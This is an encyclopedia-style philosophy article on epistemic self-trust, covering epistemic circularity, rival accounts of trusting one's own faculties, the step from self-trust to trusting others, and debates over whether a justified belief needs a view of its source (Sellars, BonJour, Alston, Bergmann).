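# Self-trust in reasoning agents: must a reasoner have a view of its own reliability?

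## What does it mean to rely on one's own faculties, and why can they not all be checked independently?

Epistemic self-trust is the trust that a reasoner places in its own capacities as sources of true belief. Anyone who forms beliefs depends on such capacities, for instance sight and memory, usually without thinking about how well they work. Philosophers became interested in this dependence because any check of these capacities has to use some of them, so nobody can check them all independently. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that whether people are rational in this trust was the most basic question in the theory of knowledge. Philosophers still disagree about what the trust consists of, and in particular about whether a reasoner must have some view of its own reliability. The question arises for reflective adults, small children, animals, and formal systems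 and computer programs that draw conclusions.

### Faculties and their reliability

A faculty is a general capacity that produces beliefs, such as perception, memory or inference. A belief-forming practice is a settled way of using one or more faculties to form beliefs, such as telling the time from a wristwatch or guessing a stranger's age from his face. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) describes such practices as functions that take an experience or another belief as input and produce a new belief as output. For example, when it looks to someone as if there is a tree in front of her, she comes to believe that there is one, unless she has strong enough reasons to the contrary.

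A faculty or practice is reliable, or truth-conducive, if it produces mostly true beliefs in the environment where the reasoner uses it. Alston means a tendency rather than a record, so a faculty that has hardly ever operated in normal conditions may still be reliable, though a good record in those conditions is strong evidence that it is. The tendency also concerns only the sorts of situation that people normally meet, so human eyesight is not unreliable just because a powerful demon could feed people false appearances. A practice that is reliable in one environment may be unreliable in another. Someone who has learned to judge the distance of hills by how hazy they look will do well in damp country and badly in clear mountain air, even though their eyes and their habit are the same.

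The same belief about the tree is an instance of believing in trees when things look tree-like, of forming beliefs about nearby trees from experience, and of forming beliefs about one's surroundings from experience. These ways of forming beliefs may differ in how often they lead to truth. Alston sets this matter aside because the problem of checking them arises however broadly or narrowly they are defined.

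### Relying, accepting, believing

Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, gives the most exact account of reliance. She defines relying on a fact as accepting it and planning or acting in a way that will turn out well, or probably will, if and only if the fact holds. Her example is a driver who passes what she knows to be the last petrol station on her route without stopping. The driver relies on having enough petrol in the tank for another hundred miles. She gets home if she has enough, and otherwise she has made a bad mistake.

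In this definition, accepting something means taking it as true for purposes such as planning. Anyone who believes something accepts it, but people can also accept something without explicitly believing it, by treating it as a default background assumption in their reasoning. The driver has probably never thought that the petrol will not evaporate before she arrives, but she takes it for granted in her plan. People can also rely on something false. For example, the driver may be relying on having enough petrol when the tank is nearly empty.

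Reliance also doesn't require evidence, although relying without it is usually unwise. Fricker imagines someone who flees from a predator and reaches a ravine with a rickety bridge across it. He has no evidence that the bridge will bear him, but he steps onto it because staying means certain death. Rachel Fraser and Stephen Schiffer objected that he relies only on there being some chance that the bridge will hold. Fricker answers that he relies on the bridge actually holding, because a mere chance of that won't get him across. She calls reliance without evidence *epistemic faith*, and she finds an element of it in everyone's reliance on their own faculties.

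To rely on a faculty is to use it to form beliefs, which is generally apt only if the faculty is reliable. Fricker concludes that someone may rely on her senses without having any attitude to the proposition that they are reliable. She may even disbelieve it, or suspend judgement, and go on using them with her practice and her opinion at odds. An attitude to the reliability of one's senses is higher-order, meaning that it concerns one's own beliefs, evidence or faculties rather than the outside world. Alston similarly observes that a person who forms perceptual beliefs in the ordinary way takes the reliability of the senses for granted "in practice", and may never have put the thought into words. Accounts differ on whether *trust* in one's faculties involves anything more than this, such as a belief or a feeling of confidence.

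### Why the checks run in a circle

Suppose a cook suspects that her thermometer reads too high. She puts it in a pan of water next to a second thermometer and compares the two. The second may also be faulty, but she can test it against a third or against the boiling point of water. She can check the suspect thermometer without assuming that its readings are right.

Now suppose she suspects her memory. She recalls putting the spare key in the drawer, opens the drawer, and finds it there. She has confirmed one recollection by sight, but one success shows little about a whole faculty. She wants a run of successes, and to count them she has to remember the earlier trials and how they came out. She could keep a notebook, but then she has to remember what her abbreviations stand for and that she wrote each entry before she opened the drawer. Even adding up the column takes memory, because she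 must keep one figure in mind while she reads the next. The notebook gives her a much better check, but one that still relies on memory. The reference article *Epistemology, Circularity in* makes the general point that support for the reliability of memory must, it seems, appeal to some memory beliefs.

Supporting the reliability of a faculty with an argument that depends on using that faculty is called *epistemic circularity*. Reid said that using reason to show that reason is reliable would be like trying to settle whether a man is honest by asking him (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Circularity*).

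Epistemic circularity is easy to confuse with logical circularity, Alston's term for the cruder mistake of including the conclusion among the premises. He illustrates the difference with a track-record argument. Suppose someone takes a large sample of beliefs that people have formed by perception and records what each person believed and whether it was true. She finds that 97% of the beliefs were true and concludes that sense experience is a reliable source of belief. Her conclusion is not among her premises, but the argument is epistemically circular because she can only find out whether each belief was true by using perception. Alston remarks that other kinds of creatures might be able to learn these facts without the senses, in which case they could use the same premises without circularity.

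People cannot escape this problem by adding equipment. To test the belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, a second person can go and look, or a camera can keep a continuous record and another instrument can read the photographs, but somebody still has to look at the last instrument. Alston imagines a science of ecology so advanced that one could infer the goldfinch's presence without seeing it, much as astronomers worked out that Neptune existed before anyone had observed it. But people would have built that science on observations, and would need more observations to apply it to this window on this day. He finds the same problem in the popular argument that the senses must be reliable because they let people predict and control events, since someone has to look to learn that a prediction came true.

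Alston calls a source of belief *basic* if every otherwise cogent argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source. He thinks it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, but he does not claim to have proved it. His case leaves open that an argument from pure reason could establish the reliability of the senses, and Fricker agrees that the idea of such a proof is not incoherent. She thinks an independent check is impossible, however, for a smaller group that she calls the core intellectual faculties. These are the capacity to see that an obvious truth is true and that a step in an argument is valid, together with the short-term memory that keeps the steps in mind. Every argument uses these faculties, including any argument for their reliability. It is therefore plausible that no faculty can be checked independently, and the weaker claim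 that at least some cannot be is about as secure as any in this area.

### Descartes' circle and Foley's conclusion

The best-known attempt to do better is René Descartes's *Meditations* (1641). Descartes wanted to establish that whatever he perceived clearly and distinctly was true. To perceive clearly and distinctly is, roughly, to grasp with the intellect something so evident that one cannot doubt it while attending to it. He argued that God exists and is no deceiver, and so would not have given him an intellect that goes wrong even at its best. But Descartes knew of God's existence and goodness only through arguments, and he accepted each step because he perceived it clearly and distinctly. Antoine Arnauld, one of the book's first critics, pointed out that the argument therefore relied on what it was meant to establish.

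Descartes replied that he needed God only to vouch for conclusions that he remembered having proved, once he was no longer attending to the proofs. In *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), Foley raises a problem that this reply does not address. Even if it is impossible to doubt that God exists, or that God would not let the indubitable be false, human minds might be made so that they find some falsehoods impossible to doubt. One can argue that a perfectly good God would not create such minds, but that is another argument that human minds find compelling, and the question was whether to rely on what human minds find compelling. Foley notes that Descartes sometimes seems to see the difficulty. In one reply, Descartes asks why it should bother anyone if a conviction too firm ever to be doubted appears false to God or an angel. That attitude may be sensible, but it does not ensure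 that the conviction is true.

Foley considers Descartes only the most notorious case and finds more recent philosophers in the same predicament. Donald Davidson held that, at least in the simplest cases, the objects of people's beliefs must be the causes of those beliefs, so beliefs could not be largely in error. Foley can object without showing that this is wrong. Davidson's theory rests on intricate arguments, and nobody has a guarantee that the methods behind such arguments are generally reliable. Using the theory itself as that guarantee would beg the question by assuming what is in dispute. In the book's final chapter, which appears separately as *Conclusion* (Foley, 2001), Foley concludes that every defence of our faculties begs the question, so every intellectual project involves a leap of faith in oneself that further argument or inquiry cannot remove.

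Foley denies only that people can have a certain kind of assurance. He does not say that their faculties are bad or that they are wrong to trust them. Fricker finds in his book an implicit argument that using them is permissible, because nobody can be obliged to refrain from using her faculties if she cannot form any beliefs without them. As she points out, this is permission in a weak sense. It removes a prohibition but provides no positive ground for trust. Whether an epistemically circular argument could provide such a ground is a separate and much disputed question.

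Foley also rejects some philosophers' argument that sceptics who doubt the reliability of human faculties presuppose that reliability by using their own faculties to raise the doubt. He answers that a sceptic can assume the faculties are reliable for the sake of argument, then try to show that using them carefully turns up evidence that they are unreliable. Sceptics may or may not succeed in showing this about human faculties in general, but people routinely discover particular mistakes by using their faculties.

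### Two ways of losing a belief

Evidence that takes away someone's justification for a belief is called a *defeater*, and there are at least two kinds. An overriding defeater is evidence that the belief is false. An undermining defeater is evidence that something is wrong with the way the belief was formed, whether or not the belief is true. Melis (2016), in *Undermining Defeat and Propositional Justification*, gives examples of both. In the first, someone believes that a book is on the desk because she remembers leaving it there, but her belief is overridden when she looks and sees that it isn't. In the second, Adam says that Paul McCartney was the drummer of the Beatles, and his listener concludes that McCartney played in the Beatles. Then Lauren mentions that Adam knows very little about pop music. Her remark takes away the listener's reason for thinking that McCartney was a Beatle, even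 though he was one and her remark is no evidence against it.

Melis tells the two kinds of defeater apart by asking whether each would still count against the belief if the belief had come from a different source. The empty desk would have counted against the belief about the book whatever its source. Lauren's remark counts only against a belief that came from Adam, so a listener who had read about McCartney in a biography could ignore it. An undermining defeater therefore depends on a link between a belief and its source, which is why it matters so much to whether a reasoner needs a view of its own reliability.

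### Four states

"Having a view of one's own reliability" can mean several things, so it helps to distinguish four states that a person, an animal or a machine may be in. This classification is provisional, and none of the philosophers above draws it in this form.

*Bare reliance* is using a faculty to form beliefs, and acting on them, with no attitude about the faculty's reliability. A driver at dusk relies on her eyesight in this way when she reads a road sign and takes the turning. *Confidence monitoring* is having a signal of how likely a present answer is to be right and letting it guide behaviour. When the driver is unsure of a sign, she slows down and looks again. *Source assessment* is treating a source of evidence as better or worse because of how it has performed. After misreading a few signs, the driver starts going by what her passenger reads out. A *reliability belief* is an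 explicit belief that one's own faculty or practice is, or is not, reliable, such as the driver's belief that her eyesight is poor after dark.

A reasoner can have one of these without the others, though bare reliance by definition excludes a reliability belief about the same faculty. The driver might believe that her night vision is poor because an optician told her so, and still feel sure of each sign as she reads it. She might hesitate over a blurred sign without keeping track of how her earlier readings turned out. A reasoner can also shift from one source to another after a run of errors without forming a belief about either, as a simple learning program does when it lowers the weight on an input that has led to mistakes. And a reasoner that monitors its confidence has to rely on the signal it uses to do so, which may be well or badly matched to its actual rate of error. That can itself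 be bare reliance, with no view of how good the signal is.

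## Does trusting one's faculties include believing that they are reliable?

Philosophers who write about self-trust agree that it involves relying on one's faculties, but some also require a belief that those faculties are reliable, a feeling of confidence, or a commitment to think carefully. The definition they choose affects who can have self-trust and whether someone who trusts herself can consistently refuse to trust other people.

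### What trust may add to reliance

Fricker holds that the core of self-trust is simply reliance, and that a reasoner can rely on her faculties with no attitude to their reliability, or even while doubting or disbelieving that they are reliable. Fricker thinks the doubter's position is unfortunate but possible.

Calling mere reliance trust may seem odd. When a gardener goes away and her neighbour promises to water the plants, she counts on him to be moved by his promise and by knowing that she depends on him. Fricker contrasts this with telling a secret to a known gossip so that the whole town will hear it, which is relying on the gossip to be untrustworthy. Eyes and memories cannot make or honour promises. Fricker uses the word "trust" for them only because people's reliance on their faculties goes beyond their evidence.

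Linda Zagzebski thinks self-trust requires more. Zagzebski (2013), in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, defines it as having the confidence in one's faculties that one would have if one had non-circular support for their reliability. This involves both assuming that one's faculties are generally reliable and relying on them. She separates the two because people can think a source reliable and never use it, perhaps because they have another source or don't need a belief on the subject. Her earlier book, *Epistemic Authority* (2012), has a fuller definition. According to the review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, it says that a person who trusts her faculties believes that they will get her to the truth, feels trust that they will, and treats them as if they will. Fricker accepts the feeling, which she regards as a psychological accompaniment of reliance, but her account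 differs from Zagzebski's over the belief.

Keith Lehrer's account in *Self-Trust* (1997) is even more demanding. Lehrer distinguishes believing something, which can just happen to a person, from accepting it, which involves judging it worth accepting for the sake of reaching truth and avoiding error. This is much stricter than Fricker's sense of "accept". In Lehrer's sense, people trust themselves when they accept that they are trustworthy in what they accept. They can then reuse this as a premise. For example, someone who accepts that the library is open can reason that she is trustworthy in what she accepts, so it is reasonable for her to accept that it is open.

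Tanesini (2019), in *Virtuous and Vicious Intellectual Self-Trust*, argues in effect that believing that one's faculties are reliable is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-trust. She requires a tendency to rely on one's faculties and skills, confidence in one's willpower, and a tendency to feel certain about what one's faculties deliver. Willpower matters because most inquiries need some persistence, and people can trust their minds while doubting their wills. As a young child, the poet Giacomo Leopardi is said to have asked his tutors to tie him to his chair, because he had no doubts about his ability but expected to want to wander off.

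Tanesini's case for including feelings begins with a traveller who keeps checking, on the way to the airport, that her passport is in her bag. She distinctly remembers seeing it there and fully believes that her memory is reliable. Suppose she resolves to stop checking and has the willpower to do so. She now relies on her memory, believes in it and has confidence in her will, but she is still anxious, and Tanesini concludes that she still partly mistrusts herself. One might object that the traveller just has inconsistent beliefs, since she also believes that the passport may not be there. Tanesini replies that the traveller would agree that a clear memory is good enough here, but cannot treat the question as settled because she unintentionally demands far more evidence than she needs.

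This example depends heavily on how people use the word "trust". Fricker could describe the same traveller as someone who trusts her memory and feels terrible about it. Tanesini has another argument that does not depend on the word. Someone checking whether a shop opens on Sundays, for example, might find the hours on a possibly outdated page. She must then decide whether to stop there or telephone. If she reasons about whether her evidence is sufficient, she must also decide whether her reasons for thinking so are sufficient, and so on without end. Something other than reasoning must therefore stop the process. Tanesini thinks that when people consciously choose to stop, they are guided by feelings of ease or certainty. These feelings can mislead, since people tend to find a statement truer when it is easier to take in, which can be a matter of larger print. If the argument works, though,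 it shows that inquirers need a signal for when to stop. Such a signal is a form of confidence monitoring, which a reasoner could have without any opinion about the faculties involved.

In most of these accounts, what a person trusts is her faculties. Tanesini's remarks about willpower are an exception. If someone's memory fails, she says, it makes sense to be disappointed but not to feel betrayed, whereas people who give up on a commitment may well feel they have betrayed themselves. Katherine Dormandy extends this idea to self-trust as a whole, arguing that epistemic self-trust is the same kind of thing as trust in another person. On her view, to trust someone is to act on the supposition that she will come through because she cares about one's need, and to hold her to the norm of doing her best within reason. Nobody can hold a faculty to a norm, but the person who has the faculties does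 much of the work of finding things out. She decides which questions to pursue, weighs conflicting evidence, and gets new glasses when she needs them. She can expect herself to do these things carefully and feel let down by herself after a sloppy mistake. Dormandy contrasts her with a child who does the least homework he can get away with. He relies on himself to finish it but doesn't care whether he learns anything.

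Dormandy grants that people need to rely on their faculties to form beliefs, and objects only to calling this self-trust. She also allows that someone can trust a person without believing that the person will succeed, since hope may be enough when there is no better option. So her account, though in some ways the richest of the five, does not require trust to include a belief in reliability.

### A toddler, a sceptic and an adult who has never asked

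Three cases make the differences easier to see. A toddler sees a ball roll behind a sofa and goes to fetch it. A sceptic suspends judgement about whether her eyes are reliable but keeps using them. An adult has never considered whether his are reliable. All three rely on their sight. Most of the verdicts below are inferences from the definitions, since the philosophers do not discuss all of these cases.

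| Account | Toddler | Sceptic | Adult who has never asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fricker | Trusts her eyes | Trusts her eyes, though her theory conflicts with her practice | Trusts her eyes |
| Tanesini | Has some form of self-trust | Probably trusts herself, if she still feels sure of what she sees | Trusts herself, if she has the usual feelings and some confidence in her will |
| Zagzebski | Relies and may feel confident, but may lack the belief | Lacks trust, if she has really given up the belief | Trusts her eyes, if an unspoken assumption counts as a belief |
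| Lehrer | Lacks self-trust, because she does not evaluate her beliefs | Lacks trust in her eyes | Unclear, because she may never have evaluated her own trustworthiness |
| Dormandy | Relies on her eyes, but can hardly hold herself to norms yet | May trust herself as an inquirer while doubting her eyes | Trusts herself, if she cares about getting things right and expects it of herself |

Tanesini uses young children as evidence for her account. She says that in mature, reflective people, beliefs about their own competence supplement the other components of self-trust. She argues that these beliefs cannot be essential, because young children and other creatures that lack the means for reflective self-knowledge are still capable of some form of self-trust. She presents this as an intuition, and someone who thinks that self-trust requires a belief could answer that children merely rely on their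 faculties. The example therefore doesn't settle which account is right, but it does show that a creature can use its eyes successfully before it can form a view about them, and all five philosophers can agree on that.

The adult creates a problem for Zagzebski. According to the review of her book, she regards trust in one's faculties as natural and as present before reflection, so she presumably thinks that ordinary people believe their faculties are reliable without ever having considered the question. If someone asked the adult whether her eyes were reliable, she would say yes immediately. That gives Zagzebski's view some support, but it does not show that the adult believed it all along. A person who has never wondered whether Norway has more than ten thousand trees will also say yes immediately, and she seems to form the belief on the spot. If the adult's belief about her eyes is like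 this, she relied on them for decades without it, as Fricker holds.

Zagzebski could reply that the belief is only an assumption that the adult makes whenever she acts on what she sees. Her 2013 definition suggests this reading, since it is framed in terms of assuming reliability. But the toddler also assumes, in the same practical way, that the ball is where it seemed to go. Zagzebski's belief would then be close to what Fricker already includes in reliance, and it would be hard to say why the adult has it and the toddler does not. A reliability belief distinguishes one reasoner from another only if it is more definite, such as a thought that the person can state, doubt, or use as a premise.

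Zagzebski thinks that philosophers are easily misled about the sceptic. Virtually everyone, she says, believes that it is possible to find out how the world is, including sceptics, who keep the belief even after arguing that it has no support. If she is right, most people who call themselves sceptics have all the parts of self-trust but lack an argument for the belief. She offers this as an observation and cites no studies. Fricker's account doesn't depend on how common real sceptics are, because she claims only that a person could doubt their faculties and go on using them. Such a person is easiest to imagine when the doubt is limited. For example, a man who has read about the failings of eyewitnesses may seriously doubt his memory for faces and still greet people in the street.

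### From trusting oneself to trusting others

Richard Foley and Zagzebski both argue that people who trust themselves must, to be consistent, also trust others. Suppose a stranger believes that the museum closes early on Mondays. According to what Foley calls *epistemic universalism*, her belief gives anyone else a reason to believe it too, even someone who knows nothing about her, unless there is evidence against the belief or her competence. Fricker takes this reason to be strong enough for outright belief. The *epistemic egoist*, by contrast, takes other people's word only when he has evidence that they are reliable on the subject.

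Foley defends universalism by appealing to two facts that people learn through their own faculties: human beings have broadly similar intellectual equipment, and they absorb most of their opinions from parents, teachers and others around them, who acquired theirs in much the same way. He argues that someone who knows this risks inconsistency if he trusts himself but not other people. Fricker points out that Foley doesn't say exactly where the inconsistency arises. The argument could start from a person's belief that he is reliable, or simply from the fact that he relies on himself. She examines both versions, which turn out to be quite different arguments.

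### Starting from a reliability belief

If the person believes that he is reliable, he can reason as follows.

1. My faculties are reliable.
2. They are reliable because of certain features that I have, such as normal human eyesight, memory and reasoning.
3. Other people have the same features.
4. So other people are very probably reliable too, and I should believe what they believe unless I have evidence against it.

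Fricker accepts this pattern of inference. If certain features explain why one person is reliable, then others with those features are probably reliable too. In her example, someone who was well taught in science at school can infer that her schoolfellows were too, and trust them about chemistry. But the inference depends on facts about the world, which may be unfavourable. A reasoner might be alone, or might find that everyone around her is hopelessly unreliable.

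Fricker objects that Foley's second premise is false for most of the beliefs that matter. Normal equipment makes people reliable about dull things, such as the obvious properties of objects in front of them, which they seldom need to be told. They want to know what happened at an important meeting, or which laptop is the best value for a small budget, and whether someone is right about such things depends on her training, experience and care. Foley's appeal to shared upbringing also fails to support universalism. At most it supports trusting people who had the same upbringing, and the stranger at the bus stop may not have had it. Fricker adds that comparison with oneself is often irrelevant. A patient with no medical ability can know that her doctor went to an excellent medical school, and trust the doctor's diagnosis.

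Zagzebski also rejects the argument from upbringing, for a different reason. Even if someone is reliable and took 90% of his beliefs from a group, it does not follow that the group is reliable. The beliefs its members passed on may be more accurate than their beliefs as a whole. For example, villagers might teach their children what they know about crops but not their many false suspicions about their neighbours.

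Zagzebski thinks that Foley's point about similar equipment still holds, and she uses it to argue against an egoist who cares about the truth. By using her own faculties, the egoist discovers that other people have the same ones, and since she assumes that hers are reliable, she must assume that theirs are too. She could still decline to rely on theirs, because thinking a source reliable does not oblige anyone to use it. But she would then be rejecting many truths just because they came from other people's faculties, which suggests that she values her own faculties more than the truth. Zagzebski argues that if the egoist does care about the truth, she trusts herself when she is *conscientious*, meaning that she is forming beliefs with care for whether they are true. She does this before she has any evidence that being conscientious works, because she has to trust herself to gather that evidence.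 Consistency then requires her to trust other people who are equally conscientious and have similar abilities and circumstances.

Fricker, commenting on Zagzebski's book, says that it contains no new form of argument, and reads it as starting from the mere fact of self-trust. The argument in the 2013 paper, however, relies heavily on the egoist's assumption that she herself is reliable, so it starts at least partly from a belief. Zagzebski's requirement of conscientiousness also partly answers Fricker's point that people with the same equipment use it very differently, but nobody can tell by looking at a stranger how carefully she checked the museum's opening hours. If one needs some sign of care before trusting her, the result is close to the egoist's policy of asking for evidence, and if one may presume that she was careful, that presumption must itself be defended.

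### Starting from reliance alone

A reasoner with no view of her own reliability has no belief from which to infer that anyone else is reliable. Any requirement of consistency on her must therefore apply directly to what she does. The obvious candidate is the rule to treat like cases alike. Fricker illustrates it with a teacher who discovers that several pupils have stolen from the stationery cupboard. The teacher is unsure whether the offence deserves punishment, but once she has punished one pupil, fairness requires her to punish the others, even if punishing the first was a mistake.

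Applied to trust, the argument starts with a person who learns that she and other people are equally reliable, but not whether they are reliable. She treats her own faculties as reliable by using them, so she must treat other people's as reliable too. This conclusion concerns only her conduct, and she could follow it without believing that anyone, including herself, is reliable.

Fricker's earlier objection, that people are not equally reliable on the topics that matter, applies here too. But she thinks this version fails even if people are equally reliable. Whether the rule applies depends on why a person relies on herself, and in Fricker's view the best that can be said for this reliance is that nobody can avoid it. She returns to the fugitive on the rickety bridge. Once he is safely across, he can refuse to cross other bridges in the same condition without being inconsistent, because he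 had no choice about the first bridge and now he has one. Similarly, a person who has to use her own faculties may decline to rely on someone else's, because she can avoid doing so.

One might reply that the reasoner relies on her faculties because she believes they are reliable, and that nothing else could make sense of her doing so. The argument would then be no different from the earlier one, because it would depend on that belief. Fricker accepts that beliefs can pass on requirements to actions in this way, but on her account people's reliance on their faculties need not rest on such a belief.

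Fricker also asks why anyone should obey the rule that like cases be treated alike. Someone who accepts a chocolate on one day and refuses it on another, for no reason, has broken the rule, but it doesn't matter. It matters with the pupils because they are owed fair treatment. She suspects that universalism is motivated by a similar feeling, that we owe it to other people to presume them reliable, as a court presumes a defendant innocent. Fricker thinks that this is the best case a universalist can make, but she rejects it because respect for a person has no bearing on whether her beliefs are true. It might be respectful to agree with someone about when the museum closes, but that is no evidence that she is right. People can also show respect by listening carefully and being ready to change their minds.

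The weakest part of Fricker's reply is her claim that trust in others is avoidable. An adult can decide not to believe a particular stranger, and can be wary of a whole class of people, such as salesmen. But small children cannot check their parents' credentials, and Fricker concedes that everyone goes through a period of uncritical trust in what others teach. For this reason, she says, people can find independent grounds for trusting others only in particular cases, never for everything they have learned from others at once. An adult deciding whether to believe a stranger relies on language, common knowledge and standards of evidence that she took from other people before she could question any of it. That early trust was as hard to avoid as her reliance on her own eyes, so the contrast with the bridge applies to her trust in the stranger, which she can withhold, but not to what she learned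 as a child.

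## Must a belief be backed by a view of its source in order to be justified?

A toddler who fetches a ball from behind the sofa has no opinion about how good her eyes are. Philosophers disagree about whether she is still justified in believing that the ball is there. A belief is justified, roughly, if it is reasonable given the aim of believing truths and avoiding errors. On most accounts, knowledge requires justification or something like it, so if the toddler isn't justified, she probably doesn't know where the ball is either.

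Many philosophers have thought that a belief needs more than a reliable source or good evidence to be justified. They have traditionally added a higher-order requirement, as Graf (2025) notes in *Epistemic Justification and Higher-Order Requirements*. In the version discussed here, the believer must have some view of where her belief came from and whether that source leads to truth. The toddler has no such view, so her belief would be unjustified under this requirement.

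### Sellars's observer

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave one of the best-known statements of the demand that a justified belief be backed by a view of its source. *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?* (Sellars 1956) asks when a remark such as "This is green" expresses knowledge. Sellars considers the suggestion that the speaker needs only a reliable habit of saying or thinking "This is green" when, and only when, she is looking at a green object in standard conditions. Other people who knew about her habit could then infer from her remark that something green was there, as they infer the temperature from a thermometer, which would give the remark what Sellars calls *authority*.

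Sellars thinks that the speaker must also recognise this authority herself. To do so she must be able to make the inference others make, so she must know that her saying "This is green" is a reliable sign of something green. She therefore needs a reliability belief that amounts to knowledge. Sellars's reason is that calling someone's state knowledge places it in what he calls "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say and are able to justify it, and so does more than describe her psychology.

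This seems to make knowledge impossible to acquire. A person presumably learns that her colour reports are reliable by repeatedly observing that the things she called green were green. If she could not observe this without already knowing that her reports were reliable, she could never start. Sellars answers that a child says "This is green" in front of green things for years before any of these remarks expresses knowledge. Later, when she has the necessary concepts, she can remember those occasions and cite them as evidence for her reliability. This requires her to know now that they took place, but not to have known it at the time.

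Sellars's answer stops the regress from running back through time, but the evidence she now cites comes from memory. If observations must be supported by knowledge that they are reliable, memories seem to need similar support. Sellars would probably reply that this objection assumes a chain of support that has to end somewhere, and he rejects that picture. He thinks observations and general truths support each other, and the whole is rational because people can question any part of it, though not everything at once. This may describe an educated adult's beliefs quite well, but the toddler does not yet have a body of beliefs of this kind.

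### Norman the clairvoyant

The American philosopher Laurence BonJour defends the demand with an example that Gage (2015) quotes in full in *Phenomenal Conservatism and the Subject's Perspective Objection*. A man called Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, in conditions that usually hold. He has no evidence for or against the existence of such a power or his having it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. He has no other evidence about where the President is.

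If reliability were sufficient for justification, Norman's belief would be justified. BonJour thinks it plainly is not. Someone who knew about the power could see that Norman was right for a good reason, but from Norman's own perspective it is an accident that his belief is true, and BonJour holds that his perspective is what counts. In a related case, Samantha believes she is clairvoyant and insists that the President is in New York despite evidence that he is elsewhere. She may be unreasonable simply because she ignores that evidence. Norman has no contrary evidence to ignore, so if he is unreasonable too, he must lack something else. BonJour concludes that he lacks a reason to think his belief is true.

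BonJour also has a general argument, which Alston (1983), in *What's Wrong with Immediate Knowledge?*, examines in detail. Suppose someone claims that a belief is justified, without support from other beliefs, by some feature such as having come from normal eyesight. BonJour says that the feature can justify the belief only if there is a good argument of this form:

1. This belief has the feature.
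2. Beliefs with the feature are very likely to be true.
3. So this belief is very likely to be true.

BonJour adds that the believer must possess this justification herself, so she must be justified in believing the premises. Her belief then depends on other justified beliefs after all. He argues that a person who accepts a belief without a good reason to think it true neglects the pursuit of truth and is "epistemically irresponsible".

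### Being justified and showing it

Alston agrees that the premises of BonJour's argument must be true whenever a belief is justified, but asks why the believer must also be justified in believing them. In *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, he compares this to eating a meal. Cardboard would not nourish someone, but real food will, whether or not he has ruled out that it is cardboard. Alston uses the comparison against a sceptic who says that a man cannot know that a car is parked outside unless he knows that no all-powerful spirit is producing his visual experience. Alston accepts that a spirit's interference would deprive the man of knowledge, but denies that the man must know there is no interference.

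Alston attributes the demand's appeal to a confusion between levels. The belief that there is a ball behind the sofa is about a ball, while the belief that one is *justified* in believing this is about one's own standing as a believer. The second belief needs different support, such as information about one's eyesight and the light. He thinks that philosophers who fail to separate the two beliefs demand this support for the first as well.

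Alston finds an example in Keith Lehrer, who argued that nobody can justifiably conclude that a thing is red from its looking red unless she knows that the conditions are standard and her vision is normal. Alston accepts that the conditions have to be suitable, and that someone trying to find out whether she is really seeing a red thing needs evidence that they are. But someone who just sees a red thing isn't trying to find that out. Bruce Aune similarly argued that clear-headed people never accept a claim just because somebody makes it. Alston replies that this is true of a listener, who can learn the fact only through the speaker and so has to consider whether the speaker is in a position to know, but that the speaker may have the fact in plain view.

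Alston suspects a second confusion, between being justified and *justifying*, the activity of showing that a belief is reasonable. He often takes himself to know that his wife is upset when he would struggle to say how he can tell. Likewise, people can learn what is happening in their town from a newspaper they unthinkingly assume is reliable, even if they could not defend that assumption.

These diagnoses would explain why someone might accept the demand without an argument, but BonJour has an argument from responsibility. Alston takes this argument to mean that a justified belief breaks no intellectual obligation. The question is then whether people are obliged not to believe what they see unless they have reasons to think conditions are good. BonJour could say that responsible people decide what to believe based on the reasons available to them, because they have nothing else to go on.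 Alston answers that a person who sees a truck coming down the street cannot choose whether to believe it is there. Even if people could choose, they might be obliged to refrain from believing when the light is in fact bad, whatever they think of the light. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, also concludes that BonJour relies on a very questionable conception of rationality and responsibility.

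*Alston's "Epistemic Level Confusion" and Disguised Fideism* argues that someone who thinks every belief needs a justification can use Alston's distinction to avoid the sceptic's challenge only by becoming a fideist, that is, someone who rests her beliefs on faith. Alston could accept part of this criticism, since he grants that people need a reflective view of their beliefs to answer a sceptic or to be fully aware of their own situation as believers. Someone who never forms such a view will be unable to defend her beliefs about what she sees, but Alston denies that this takes away her right to hold them.

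### Bergmann's dilemma

The demand also seems to lead to an infinite regress. Suppose that Norman reads in a horoscope that he is clairvoyant and believes it. He now has a view of his source, but his belief about the President is hardly better justified. To help, a view of the source must itself be justified. By the same demand, that requires a justified view of where this view came from, and so on.

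Alston says that a similar regress "never gets started". On his view, a belief is justified if it satisfies a correct principle of justification, even if the believer does not know that there is such a principle. Someone who thinks a justified belief must be backed by a view of its source cannot give this answer, because it amounts to saying that no such view is necessary.

Michael Bergmann turns the regress into a wider argument in *A Dilemma for Internalism*. He defines internalism as the thesis that a belief is justified only if the believer is aware, or could become aware, of something that contributes to its justification. This awareness can be strong or weak. Suppose a woman sees a wet pavement and believes that it has been raining. She is strongly aware of the wetness if she conceives of it as relevant to whether her belief is true or justified, and weakly aware of it if she sees it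 without conceiving of it in this way. Slightly simplified, Gage's version of Bergmann's argument is as follows.

1. Internalism requires either strong awareness or weak awareness.
2. If it requires strong awareness, it leads to a vicious regress, and so to the conclusion that nobody is justified in believing anything.
3. If it requires weak awareness, it faces the same objection that internalists make to the view that reliability is enough, and loses its main motivation.
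4. So nobody should endorse internalism.

The regress in premise 2 arises because the woman must be justified in thinking that the wetness is relevant. To be justified, she must be strongly aware of something that justifies this thought, which requires another thought about relevance. She would therefore need infinitely many justified beliefs of growing complexity. An internalist may reply that she only needs to be *able* to form these beliefs, but Bergmann thinks it is no more realistic to suppose that she can form beliefs of unlimited complexity.

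The argument for premise 3 uses Norman again. Suppose his clairvoyance also gives him a mental picture of the President on Fifth Avenue. He is aware of the picture but has no idea that it bears on where the President is. He is now weakly aware of something that supports his belief, yet from his perspective it is still an accident that the belief is true. An internalist who found the original Norman unjustified should therefore find this one unjustified too. According to the review of Bergmann's *Justification Without Awareness* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, even direct awareness of the fact that makes a belief true may not help if the believer does not realise that this fact makes it true.

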